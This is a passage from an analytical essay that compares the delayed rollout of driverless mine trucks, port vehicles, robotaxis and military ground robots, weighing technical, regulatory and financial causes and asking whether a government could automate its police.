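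### Haul trucks in the Pilbara

The longest record comes from the Pilbara, an iron ore region in north-western Australia. Haul trucks there carry up to about 290 tonnes of rock at a time from the diggers to a crusher or a dump, over the same private roads all day. Rio Tinto began testing driverless trucks made by Japan's Komatsu in December 2008.

By February 2012, five trucks had covered about 570,000 kilometres, or 354,000 miles, carrying only waste rock. Rio Tinto then moved them to another mine to carry ore. Under the 3/p rule, even a perfect record over that distance would show only that the trucks failed less than once in 118,000 miles. That is far from enough for a city street, but it can be acceptable at a mine with hardly anybody on its roads.

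The trucks then spread more slowly than planned. In 2011, Rio Tinto agreed to buy 150 within four years (International Business Times, *Rio Tinto to Buy 150 Driverless Trucks in the Next 4 Years*). It had 73 in December 2016 (MIT Technology Review, 2016), and in early 2018 it planned to have a little over 140 by the end of 2019. The delay ratio was therefore about 2 at best. The company had also hoped to make half its Pilbara trucks driverless by 2015 (Mining Monthly), but in early 2018 the share was about 20%.

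Rio Tinto's driverless trains were just as late. In June 2008 the company promised them on most of its 1,300 kilometres of Pilbara track within five years, for $371 million, according to domain-b's *Rio Tinto to invest $371 million in driverless train system* (2008). They went into regular service in 2018, and Rio Tinto put the programme's cost at $940 million. That is a delay ratio of about 2 for trains on a private railway, where they meet the public only at level crossings.

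Rare situations probably explain little of the delay with the trucks, since they were already carrying ore in 2012. A more likely cause is the price of iron ore, which fell by more than half between 2011 and 2015. Machines can start work early on a bounded site, but the owner may still be slow to buy more.

Most of the Pilbara's large miners have since converted to driverless trucks. More than 90% of Rio Tinto's trucks there are now autonomous, according to Evans's *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*. BHP runs 41 driverless trucks at its South Flank mine, and the Roy Hill mine finished converting all 78 of its Caterpillar and Hitachi trucks in late 2025. Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck of the largest class in April (Komatsu 2026). According to Caterpillar's *Milestone*, buyers have shifted from mines with more than 70 trucks to some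 with fewer than 15.

The number of autonomous mining trucks grew fastest in China. The counts below come from the research company GlobalData, as reported by Mining Technology for 2025 and in GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). They include trucks that are equipped to drive themselves but may still have drivers.

| Date | China | Rest of the world | Total |
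|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2,090 | 1,742 | 3,832 |
| July 2026 | 3,843 | 1,841 | 5,684 |

China had 562 driverless trucks in 2024, and its fleet grew almost sevenfold over the next two years. The fleet in the rest of the world grew 6% in the second of those years. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) repeated a forecast of more than 1,800 driverless trucks worldwide by the end of 2025, which was about right for the world outside China but far too low overall.

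Copying a proven system can also finish on schedule. In January 2025, Freeport-McMoRan expected to have 33 driverless trucks at Bagdad by the end of that year, and all 33 were in full production by October, according to its *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Passes 50-million-Ton Mark* (2026). The delay ratio is about 0.8. Waymo kept its promises about new cities because it, too, was copying a proven system.

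### Output, collisions and the jobs that remained

Rio Tinto estimated that each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. Seven hundred hours is 8% of a year, a plausible gain for a truck that doesn't stop for meal breaks or shift changes. The company made these estimates itself, and had just approved the conversion of 48 more trucks.

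Rio Tinto attributed no injuries to its driverless trucks up to early 2018. Other mines have had accidents. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes one in Western Australia, in which a control room operator sent a driverless truck right at a junction that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know the truck would turn. The truck detected the cart but was moving at about 40 kilometres per hour and could not stop in time. The cart's driver had minor injuries.

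WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss caused by the failure of a communications trailer. Nearby vehicles lost radio contact, and two driverless trucks stopped as a precaution. Staff wrongly believed that the trucks had lost contact too, and sent two workers to drive them away. When someone switched off the last vehicle that had actually lost contact, the system released the trucks, which sounded their horns and drove on as the workers were about to board. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other got out of the way. The trucks had not detected the workers beside them.

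In both cases the system's record of the site was wrong or staff misunderstood it. A truck on a bounded site needs fewer abilities because it relies on an accurate description of the site, so errors in that description create a new danger. Bad ground can also cause accidents. Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar* attributed a collision between two driverless trucks at another Pilbara mine to road conditions, not the control system.

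Mine operators and unions can disagree even about who is still on the site. In August 2025 a driverless truck hit a shovel at Escondida, BHP's copper mine in Chile. According to *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues), the union said that people still maintained roads in the area. BHP replied that it had "totally eliminated" the exposure of people while material was moving in the pit. Both statements may be true if the company clears the area before the trucks start.

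A truck that runs around the clock, 168 hours a week, needs at least four drivers on 40-hour weeks. Automating it eliminates those jobs but creates others. Freeport-McMoRan needs controllers, builders and pit technicians at Bagdad. Its advertisement for a technician, posted by Hiring Our Heroes, lists inspecting the pit daily, checking map changes and recovering stopped trucks. Pitts reports that the company kept more than 200 of its truck drivers, some of whom moved to shovels or information technology.

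Progress has been slower underground. Li Binghao, who leads a mining technology laboratory at the University of New South Wales, told Evans that underground mines will probably stay semi-autonomous for the foreseeable future because they are more complex.

### Container terminals and factory yards

Ports adopted driverless vehicles before mines did. In 1993 the company ECT opened a terminal in Rotterdam where driverless vehicles carried containers between the quay and the stacks, and automated cranes stacked them. The vehicles navigated by a grid in the paving, in an area closed to people. Human drivers still operated the cranes that unloaded the ships.

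For a long time, few other ports followed. In 2021 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, counted 53 terminals with some automation, about 4% of the world's capacity, according to Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). The Forum concluded that no terminal was fully automated, because none had completely automated its quay cranes. McKinsey had already called the terminal that Shanghai opened in 2017 "fully automated", so the number of fully automated terminals depends on whether a crane with a remote operator counts as automated.

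The Forum also found that automated terminals were no more productive than conventional ones, and that port size, location and organisation mattered more, as Freight News reported. A study for two dockworkers' organisations, described in PortNews' *Automation?*, reached the same conclusion about productivity. It also found that automated terminals cost more to maintain and are very vulnerable to cyber-attacks. The unions had an obvious interest in the conclusion about productivity, but the Forum did not.

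Automation can still save money. The Loadstar's *The paradoxes of port productivity* explains that an automated terminal costs more to build and less to run, and that building one on an empty site is very different from converting a working one. Lloyd's List's *Benefits of terminal automation questioned* reports that productivity improves only at ports with steady volumes that serve their own hinterland.

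The best results come from new Chinese terminals. Qingdao opened one in 2017 where nine people in a control room did work that had taken about 60, and it has since announced several world records for containers moved per crane per hour. In 2021 Tianjin opened a terminal whose driverless vehicles navigate by satellite and need no markers in the ground, which should make converting existing terminals cheaper.

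*Container Terminal Automation*, from Port Economics, Management and Policy, reports that port operators also automate to avoid disruption from illness and labour disputes, although they rank this below other reasons. Arendt's ruler has a stronger motive to avoid such disruption, because a strike by his police could end his rule.

Car factories now use the method in their yards. In 2025 Tesla had new cars drive themselves, with nobody inside, from the end of the production line to the delivery lot. Musk had set 2020 as the date for a million robotaxis. At BMW's Dingolfing plant, sensors along the route track each car, and a computer outside the car plans its movements.

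### Borders, prisons, checkpoints and curfews

Some places where governments use force already resemble a bounded site.

| Place | What the government controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Border strip | Fences, cleared ground, a ban on entry | People on the other side |
| Prison | Doors, timetable, searches, a list of everyone inside | What prisoners do between searches |
| Checkpoint | Barriers, lanes, lighting, speed | Who arrives and what they carry |
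| Street under curfew | A ban on being outdoors | Homes, parked cars, anyone who ignores the ban |

Banning people from an area makes a machine's work much easier. On a busy street, a robot has to identify suspects among hundreds of people, but in an empty border strip it only has to detect a person. A curfew simplifies the task on a street in the same way, if the government accepts that the person detected might be a nurse on her way to work.

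The best-known example is the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun made by Samsung Techwin, which South Korea tested in 2010 at the edge of the Demilitarized Zone that separates it from North Korea. The machine detected people by heat and movement and could challenge them through a loudspeaker. The manufacturer said the gun could not fire unless a soldier decided to, though press reports have disagreed about whether it also had an automatic mode. Even in the zone, a person may be a North Korean trying to defect.

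Prisons have less open ground and many more people than mines, ports and depots. In 2012 a South Korean group tested three robots in a prison in Pohang. The robots were about 1.5 metres tall, moved on four wheels, and patrolled the corridors looking for signs of violence or suicide. When they detected any, they alerted the guards, who could speak to the prisoner through the robot. Lee Baik-chul, the professor who led the project, stressed that the robots would not subdue anybody, so guards still had to enter the cells. Prisons have automated more by installing doors that staff open from a control room, because a locked door holds a prisoner better than any robot yet built.

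In November 2025 the Chinese robot maker UBTech announced a 264 million yuan (about $37 million) contract to put humanoid robots at border crossings in Guangxi, next to Vietnam. Their planned jobs included guiding travellers, managing queues and helping with patrols. None of these jobs involves holding someone who refuses to stop, so officers would have to do that.

### Where the comparison with a mine fails

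A mine keeps outsiders away and the people inside want the trucks to work, whereas many people in a prison or an occupied city may want the machines to fail. Mine trucks encounter odd situations by accident, so a situation that occurs once in a million miles stays that rare. But prisoners can look for something a robot handles badly, repeat it every day and tell prisoners in other wings about it.

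Attackers can also target the controls that make the site simple. Israel used cameras, sensors and remotely operated machine guns to guard its border with Gaza. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to attack the communications towers and the guns, and its fighters broke through the fence in many places. A mine truck can usually stop safely when it loses its radio signal, but a sentry gun or robot guard that stops leaves part of a border or a prison corridor unguarded.

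A mining company can fence its land before the first truck arrives, but a curfew only empties a street if people fear whoever enforces it. A government would therefore need police or soldiers to clear the streets before they became simple enough for robots. Such robots could then help it hold the district with far fewer people, but the police or soldiers would already have had a chance to refuse to clear the streets.

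## Technical, regulatory and commercial causes of the robotaxi delay

Robotaxi companies can't fence off a city, so their software has to handle far more situations than a driverless mine truck's does. They also need permission to use public roads and investors who will keep funding them. Commentators have blamed the delay on technical difficulty, regulation and lack of funding. The actual cause matters because a dictator can change traffic laws and absorb losses, but can't fix unreliable software by decree.

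### How to tell the causes apart

A cause was binding if removing it would have brought the service sooner. Roughly, a service starts on the latest of three dates:

start of service = latest of (software is good enough, law allows it, somebody will pay)

Suppose a city allows driverless cars from 2015, investors are ready in 2016 and the software is good enough in 2020. The service starts in 2020, and an earlier law would not have made it start sooner. If the city instead waits until 2027 to allow the cars, the law delays the service by seven years.

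Nobody can observe these dates directly, but comparisons help. Comparing places that had different rules at the same time shows the effect of the rules. A company uses much the same software everywhere it operates, so if it opens in one place and not another, the reason is probably the law or local conditions. The progress of rich companies shows how far money can speed up deployment.

The comparisons have two weaknesses. First, companies choose where to start, and Waymo chose Phoenix suburbs with wide roads and little rain as well as friendly officials. Second, the three dates affect one another, since funding pays for test miles, the law limits where cars may drive them, and a regulator may withdraw a permit because the software failed.

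### States with different rules

Arizona's governor invited companies to test self-driving cars in 2015 and explicitly allowed cars with nobody aboard in 2018. Waymo began testing there with an empty driver's seat in late 2017 but did not open a driverless service to the public until October 2020. Texas allowed driverless cars statewide in 2017. Cruise started a small service in Austin in December 2022, and Waymo opened there in 2025.

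*Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) cites an estimate that investors had put at least $160 billion into driverless vehicles by late 2022. So for five years Texas had a permissive law and the industry had plenty of money, but nobody in Texas could hail a driverless car. The remaining explanation is the software, including the time companies needed to satisfy themselves that it was safe. Companies might have ignored Texas because their engineers were in California, but any company with working software had a good reason to launch where regulators would not block it.

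Regulation had a smaller effect in California. Waymo was already giving free rides in San Francisco when it applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides there. It got approval in August 2023, so the rules cost it at most about eight months of fares.

Federal rules caused less delay than the early promises might suggest. When Ford promised a robotaxi without a steering wheel in 2016, American safety standards assumed that every car had one, and a manufacturer could get exemptions for only 2,500 vehicles a year. General Motors cited regulatory uncertainty in 2024 when it shelved the Origin, a Cruise vehicle with no steering wheel. Waymo avoided the problem by using ordinary cars with steering wheels. Rinehart also thinks people exaggerated the liability problem, since courts had already dealt with earlier technologies such as cruise control.

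New York is the clearest current case of a law holding back robotaxis, because the state still requires a person at the wheel. In February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow robotaxis outside New York City (IT之家, *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望*, 2026). Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, blames the mayor, the taxi lobby and labor unions for keeping Waymo out of the city while it operated in ten others.

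Waymo clearly thinks the law is what stops it. Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million lobbying New York officials in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). Most of that seems to have concerned car insurance, since an Uber-backed group campaigning on the subject reported $12.7 million. In September, a new Waymo-backed group began campaigning for driverless cars in the state (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

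Waymo opened its Dallas service seven months after announcing it, so a change in the law might bring a service to New York within a year or two. It might take longer because the city has snow and very dense traffic. The same change would have made no difference in 2018, when Waymo could not yet run a public service even in the suburbs of Phoenix.

Some rules only raise the cost of operating. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the fine applies when a car is in the way for more than 30 minutes. During the San Francisco power cut, a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

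### Companies that gave up

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching television on her phone. Rinehart reports that federal investigators also found that Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. Arizona's governor barred Uber from testing on the state's roads.

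Uber transferred its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. But Waymo kept testing in Arizona under the same governor, and opened its service there two and a half years after the crash. Herzberg's death may have made the whole industry more cautious, but it did not prevent a company with better software from operating in the state.

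Lyft gave up its own self-driving project in 2021. Argo AI closed in 2022 after Ford and then Volkswagen stopped funding it. Rinehart attributes these exits to pressure to cut costs during the pandemic and to the rising cost of development. Ford could have afforded to continue, so Argo lost its funding mainly because its owners no longer expected a product soon enough to justify the expense.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet, according to The Week. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Officials said the company had not at first told them about the dragging. Cruise disputed this.

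Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere, including in Texas and Arizona, where they were still legal. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company, and cited the time and money that expansion would take. Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco under the same regulators throughout. California's rules therefore stopped Cruise for a while, but it failed because of its software, its conduct after the crash, and then General Motors' unwillingness to pay for a recovery.

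Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, cancelled its car project in early 2024 after a decade of work, without ever offering the public a ride.

Apple, Ford and General Motors all gave up after Waymo opened in Phoenix, so their exits can't explain why the first robotaxi service was late. They may help explain why the service spread slowly afterwards and why Waymo has so little American competition. Waymo needed an owner willing to fund it for more than a decade, but money alone wasn't enough, since these companies had it too.

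### What a ride costs

Waymo does not publish what its cars cost or how many people work in its depots, so outsiders can estimate only some of the cost of a ride and cannot tell whether the ride makes money.

Nearly half of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 were empty and earned no fare, so each mile with a passenger required 1.92 miles of driving, up from 1.70 in the second quarter. If every mile costs the same to drive, a passenger mile became 13% more expensive. Hubbard also found that the cars stopped for remote assistance equally often per mile in both quarters, so an empty car needs about as much help as a full one. Ride-hailing companies leave the cost of empty miles to their drivers, but Waymo has to pay for its own.

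Remote operators add little to the cost of a Waymo ride. In February 2026, Waymo had 70 on duty and provided about 400,000 rides a week, which works out to 1.8 minutes of operator time per ride, or about 90 cents if an operator costs $30 an hour. A human driver averaging 20 miles per hour would need 25 minutes to drive the roughly 8.2 miles that a California ride involves, including the empty miles.

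Depot staff could offset much of the saving from removing drivers. Cruise had 1.5 workers per car, and a taxi that runs two shifts a day needs only two drivers, so Cruise had saved very little labor.

According to Huxiu, the materials in the Chinese company Pony.ai's latest sensors and computers cost 70% less than before, and its cars now cover their own costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Pony.ai says in its results filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), that insuring one of its cars costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025.

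The company still had an operating loss of $68.7 million in the third quarter, because of overheads such as research and preparing new cities. The fleet it needs to break even is

cars needed = overheads ÷ profit per car

Pony.ai's operating expenses were $76.6 million for the quarter. If each car cleared a hypothetical $20 a day, it would earn about $1,840 a quarter, and the company would need about 42,000 cars to cover those expenses, 15 times its present fleet. This calculation leaves out income from trucks and licences, which sustained the company when money was scarce. In 2022, the year its chief executive told staff that the first goal was to survive, trucks earned $22.4 million and robotaxis $9.0 million.

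Costs like these limit how fast a robotaxi service grows once the cars work. They would limit a police force less, because it does not need to make a profit and a patrol car does its job even with nobody aboard. The force would still have to pay for mechanics, however.

### China, where the state wants the technology

China is the best available test of whether government support removes the delay. Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026) describes a zone in Beijing where more than 1,500 vehicles, including unmanned patrol vehicles, have driven over 70 million kilometres. It also describes similar plans in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Global Times is a state newspaper that promotes the industry, but its account is still evidence of what the government wants.

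| Company | Fleet in 2026 | Reach | Finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | Not published | 30 cities by October | Reported profit per car in Wuhan |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September, target 3,500 by the end of the year | Four largest mainland cities, with others starting | Loss-making |
| WeRide | More than 1,800 vehicles on 31 July | More than 60 cities in 13 countries | Loss-making |

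Pony.ai and WeRide together have more vehicles than Waymo's 4,000. Baidu covered about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. That is less than Waymo drove in California alone.

Robotaxi services did not start sooner in China than in the United States. Baidu got permission for paid rides with no staff in the car in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, nearly two years after Waymo opened in Phoenix. Baidu took about nine years from starting work on driverless cars in 2013, and Waymo took about eleven from the start of Google's project in 2009. Baidu may have been two years faster because it learned from others. Even with state support, it did not produce working software in the four or five years that forecasts of the mid-2010s implied.

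China also kept strict rules. Companies move from testing with safety staff aboard to "demonstration operations" with paying passengers, and then to full commercial service. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes the demonstration permit that Xpeng received in Guangzhou in October as the last major test before commercial approval. Shanghai issued its first eight such permits only in July 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025). By mid-2026 Baidu's cars had driven 350 million kilometres, 240 million of them without safety staff, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

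China has frozen new autonomous driving permits twice. The first freeze began in late 2024 and lasted several months, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting. The second followed the Baidu outage.

The later freeze followed a mass failure on the evening of 31 March 2026, when about 100 of Baidu's cars stopped in the streets of Wuhan, some on fast ring roads. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers and that a safety rule then made them stop where they were, but neither Baidu nor the government has published the cause. Several other cars ran into the stopped cars from behind. One passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road, and the emergency button did not help.

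China suspended new robotaxi permits nationwide in April. Regulators finished a review in late June, and cities then gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). In Wuhan, some of Baidu's cars returned in July with safety drivers. By August people could book rides again, but only in outlying districts with simpler roads.

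The freeze's effect on Baidu's rivals is less clear. Bloomberg's sources said that companies could not add cars, but Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reports that Pony.ai added about 250 in the two months to 24 May, possibly under permits it already had. Pony.ai then added more than 1,000 by the end of September, about twice as many a month. This pattern is consistent with a freeze that slowed growth without stopping it, but rising factory output would produce the same pattern.

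The government responded to the Wuhan failure by demanding better software. A mandatory national standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The draft that ifeng describes requires a car to handle a lost connection without remote assistance. Police robots would need this ability even more, since opponents can attack the connection, as Hamas did at the Gaza border.

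The protests in Wuhan also suggest that a dictator couldn't automate the police simply by ordering it. China's government paused a technology it wanted because taxi drivers were angry. A government that replaced its police would threaten the jobs of armed people it still needed until the machines were ready.

### Which causes a government would share

The table applies the binding-cause test to each part of the delay. The dates for software are the least certain because they were inferred by ruling out legal and financial causes.

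| Cause | When and where it was binding | Would a government automating its police face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software could not handle enough rare situations | Everywhere until about 2017, and still for conditions the cars avoid, such as freeway construction zones | Yes |
| Developers had to satisfy themselves and others that the cars were safe | Phoenix, about 2017 to 2020 | Only as far as it minds mistakes |
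| The law or a regulator withheld permission | Fares in San Francisco, December 2022 to August 2023; New York in 2026; new permits in China, late 2024 to early 2025 and April to July 2026 | No, unless its own officials disagree |
| Workers feared for their jobs | Wuhan in 2024, New York City in 2026 | Yes, and the workers would be its own police |
| Owners stopped paying | Uber, Lyft, Argo AI, Apple and Cruise, 2020 to 2024, but not the first service | Less, since it needs no profit |
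| Overheads and running costs | Growth of fleets since the services opened | Partly, since it has a budget |
| Many cars failed together | Baidu in Wuhan, April to August 2026 | Yes, and opponents could cause it on purpose |

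## Military ground robots that fell short of their forecasts

Armies avoid most of the legal and commercial obstacles that robotaxi companies face. They own the land they train on, seldom face court over accidents in war zones, and don't need fares. If those obstacles had been the main cause of the delays in robotics, military ground robots should have arrived early. Instead, the United States missed its best-known target for them by a wide margin.

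In the defence authorisation act for 2001, which became law in October 2000, Congress set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015. An uncrewed ground vehicle has no one aboard, whether it drives itself or a person drives it remotely. The act specified "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so a tank driven by someone in another vehicle would have counted.

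Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* reports that Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, admitted the Army would fall well short of Congress's goal. She called the goal "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, although robots had been useful against roadside bombs. American combat units still have almost no uncrewed combat vehicles at the end of 2026, so the delay ratio is more than 1.7. Congress may have meant the figure more as a push than as a forecast, but the armed forces got less than a tenth of the way there.

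### Three races in the desert

By 2002, more than a decade of military-funded research on driverless vehicles had produced "only a few slow and clumsy prototypes", according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. That year the Pentagon let its research agency, DARPA, try a public race with a cash prize.

| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
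| March 2004 | About 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | 15 | None | About 7.5 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, one of them after the ten-hour limit | Stanford, 6 hours 53 minutes |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air force base, with traffic | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon, a little over 4 hours |

R&D World's *It's Not a Mirage* quotes DARPA's director, Tony Tether, as saying that in 2004 his staff thought seven and a half miles was "quite an achievement". Nineteen months later, the best distance was nearly 18 times as long. DARPA announced that the 2005 race conclusively showed driverless vehicles could cross long stretches of difficult ground at speeds useful to an army.

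However, a winner's success shows little about the typical machine. Five of the 23 cars finished in 2005. If each had the same 22% chance of finishing, independently of the others, there was a 99.6% chance that at least one would finish. An army that sent 23 such vehicles across the desert would have lost 18 on the first trip. Even the winner's clean run of 132 miles implies, by the 3/p rule, only that the car probably fails less than once in 44 miles.

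The organisers had also removed much of the long tail of rare situations. In 2005 they closed the course to other traffic and gave each team the route as a list of GPS points two hours before the start. The 2007 race had traffic, but only the other robots and about 50 cars with professional drivers, and there were no pedestrians or traffic lights. The races took place on bounded sites, and nobody tried to stop the vehicles.

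The results still impressed the people who later made forecasts. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's driverless car project in 2009, and Sergey Brin made his five-year forecast in 2012. Waymo first offered driverless rides to the public thirteen years after the 2007 race.

### Five programmes

The five military programmes below are the best known, so, like the famous promises about cars, they are not a random sample.

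| Programme | Aim | Cost | Outcome | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Combat Systems, US, from 2003 | Crewed vehicles and robots linked by one network | $108 billion planned, mostly for other things than robots | Vehicles cancelled in 2009, the robots' navigation system in 2011 | Doubts about the design, and no agreed requirement |
| SWORDS, US, from 2004 | A small tracked robot with a machine gun, driven remotely | About $200,000 each | Three went to Iraq in 2007 and never fired in combat | Unintended movements in tests |
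| LS3, US, from 2010 | A four-legged robot that carries 400 pounds for 20 miles behind a squad | About $42 million | Shelved in 2015 | Too loud |
| Robotic Combat Vehicle, US, from 2019 | Armed scouts and escorts for crewed vehicles | Almost $3 million each | Halted in May 2025 | Price and dependence on one supplier |
| Uran-9, Russia, tested in Syria in 2018 | A tracked vehicle of over 10 tonnes with a cannon and missiles, driven remotely | Not published | Accepted into service in 2019 despite repeated losses of control | A military researcher judged such robots unready for ordinary combat |

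### Armies that changed their minds

Future Combat Systems was the most ambitious of the five. *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described it as 18 systems, including ground vehicles, aircraft, sensors and munitions, some crewed and some not. The Army planned to write thousands of requirements and develop everything in about five and a half years.

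Francis (2009) told a Senate subcommittee in *Defense Acquisitions* that the programme could not have been carried out within a reasonable time and budget. When it began, only 40% of its critical technologies were near maturity, although Pentagon policy called for all of them to be mature. The software estimate grew from 33 million to over 114 million lines of code, and the radios the network depended on came from other programmes that were late. By 2009 the Army had spent about 60% of the programme's development money but had reached only the preliminary design.

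The Defense Secretary, Robert Gates, cancelled the vehicles that April. He had unanswered questions about their design and, GAO later reported, worried that they did not reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. According to the Congressional Research Service (2009), he also objected to the lack of any role for the heavily armoured trucks that had protected soldiers there.

Work on the software meant to drive the robots continued for two more years under the old specifications. These required, for example, that a vehicle go backwards as fast as forwards and that the software work in a network that no longer existed as planned. GAO's *Cancellation of the Army’s Autonomous Navigation System* (2012) reports that the Army ended the work in 2011, partly because users' priorities kept changing and the Pentagon never approved a requirement for the vehicle that would carry the system. The Army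 expected to free about $2.5 billion over five years by cancelling both. It also tried to salvage other equipment from the programme, including small ground robots, but GAO reported in 2011 that the Army had stopped this effort in early production because of test results.

The Army changed its plans for the Robotic Combat Vehicle just as often. According to Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025), it planned three sizes in 2019, focused on the light one in 2023, and moved to a single common chassis in 2024, with the first unit due to receive the vehicle in fiscal year 2028. Textron had won the competition by March 2025, but two months later a general told staff by email that development would stop. Army officials told reporters they wanted several suppliers and did not want to "pay almost $3 million per copy", according to Breaking Defense's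 *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*. Leaders were also seeking 8% budget cuts at the time. The successor has a price limit of $650,000 per vehicle, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*.

Armies therefore had a problem with demand too, but a different one from a taxi company's. They had money but did not decide what the robot was for. A ruler who knows exactly which job he wants a machine to do, such as holding a bridge, could avoid much of the delay this caused.

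### Rough ground

The software was also unfinished, so unsettled requirements don't explain everything. When the Army cancelled the navigation system, its developers had completed about 90% of the hardware and 75% of the software, and had shown the system avoiding obstacles and following another vehicle at moderate speeds. Independent testers had not yet tried it. The unfinished quarter of the software included the hardest parts, which were driving at the higher speeds the Army required and following a soldier on foot without hitting him.

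Speed is hard off the road partly because a vehicle has trouble seeing holes from a distance. For a sensor at height h, a ditch of width w at distance d takes up an angle, in radians, of roughly

angle = h × w ÷ d²

From a sensor two metres above the ground, a ditch one metre wide and 30 metres away takes up about an eighth of a degree of the vertical view. A rock one metre high at the same distance takes up nearly two degrees, 15 times as much. A vehicle that doubles its speed needs about four times the distance to stop, so it must detect the ditch from four times as far away, where the ditch looks about 16 times smaller. Long grass can hide the ditch altogether.

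In 2011, a team of robotics experts compared the Army's navigation system with six others, including the one in Google's car, and found nothing unique in its basic navigation. The team acknowledged that the Army's system had worked off-road, while the commercial systems had driven almost entirely on paved roads. The team ran no field tests and relied on demonstrations its members had seen earlier. Google's software needed nine more years before it could drive the public through some suburbs, so the Army's probably had a long way to go too.

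The problem remained thirteen years later. After the Army assessed software for the Robotic Combat Vehicle in June 2024, an official said that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy." The January 2025 version of the Congressional Research Service briefing quotes another official, who said the technology needed "a lot of intervention where the soldier has to step in."

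### Lost signals and breakdowns

Remote driving avoids most of the software problem but depends on a radio link. At a Russian military conference in 2018, the researcher Andrei Anisimov described the performance in Syria of the Uran-9, a remotely driven armed robot. Operators lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among buildings they could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away, while the army had expected several kilometres. Parts of the running gear failed, the cannon sometimes fired late, and the vehicle could not shoot accurately while moving.

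Anisimov thought that such robots would need another 10 to 15 years, until 2028 to 2033, before they could do their job in ordinary combat. He had no commercial interest in the forecast, which is not yet due.

The short range in towns matters for policing because an operator who must stay within a few streets of the robot is nearly as exposed as the officer he replaced. But a government using the robots in its own country could relay the signal through its mobile network, an option the Russians in Syria could not count on.

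LS3, built by Boston Dynamics for DARPA, handled rough ground better than most wheeled robots, and marines tried it during an exercise in Hawaii in 2014. But the marines had no good way to repair it on patrol. If a robot carrying 400 pounds of equipment breaks down ten miles from base, the squad has to carry the load or abandon it, and would have been better off packing less.

### What soldiers would trust

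LS3 had a petrol engine, and DARPA paid for a quieter version in 2013. The marines still concluded that its noise would give away their position. Boston Dynamics' smaller electric robot was quiet but could carry only about 40 pounds. Neither the noise nor the small payload would matter much to a police force that wants people to notice its robots.

Trust was a harder problem for SWORDS because it had a gun. In early 2005 the Army planned to send 18 of the robots to Iraq that spring, but only three arrived, in 2007. A soldier drove each one by remote control, chose its targets and decided when to fire. In 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army executive responsible, told a conference that the gun had started moving when it was not supposed to. He feared that one really bad accident might delay another attempt by 10 or 20 years.

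Early reports that the Army had pulled the robots out of Iraq because they moved on their own were wrong. The manufacturer said the movements had happened in tests before deployment and traced them to ordinary faults such as a loose wire. Nobody was hurt. But soldiers in Iraq kept the robots in fixed positions behind sandbags, where a gun on a tripod would have done about as well. A gun that moves by itself even once can kill the people beside it, so soldiers have good reason to demand far more reliability from it than from a robot that inspects bombs. Police officers who had to work next to an armed robot would presumably demand the same, whatever their government thought of the risk to the public.

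### Ukraine's supply robots

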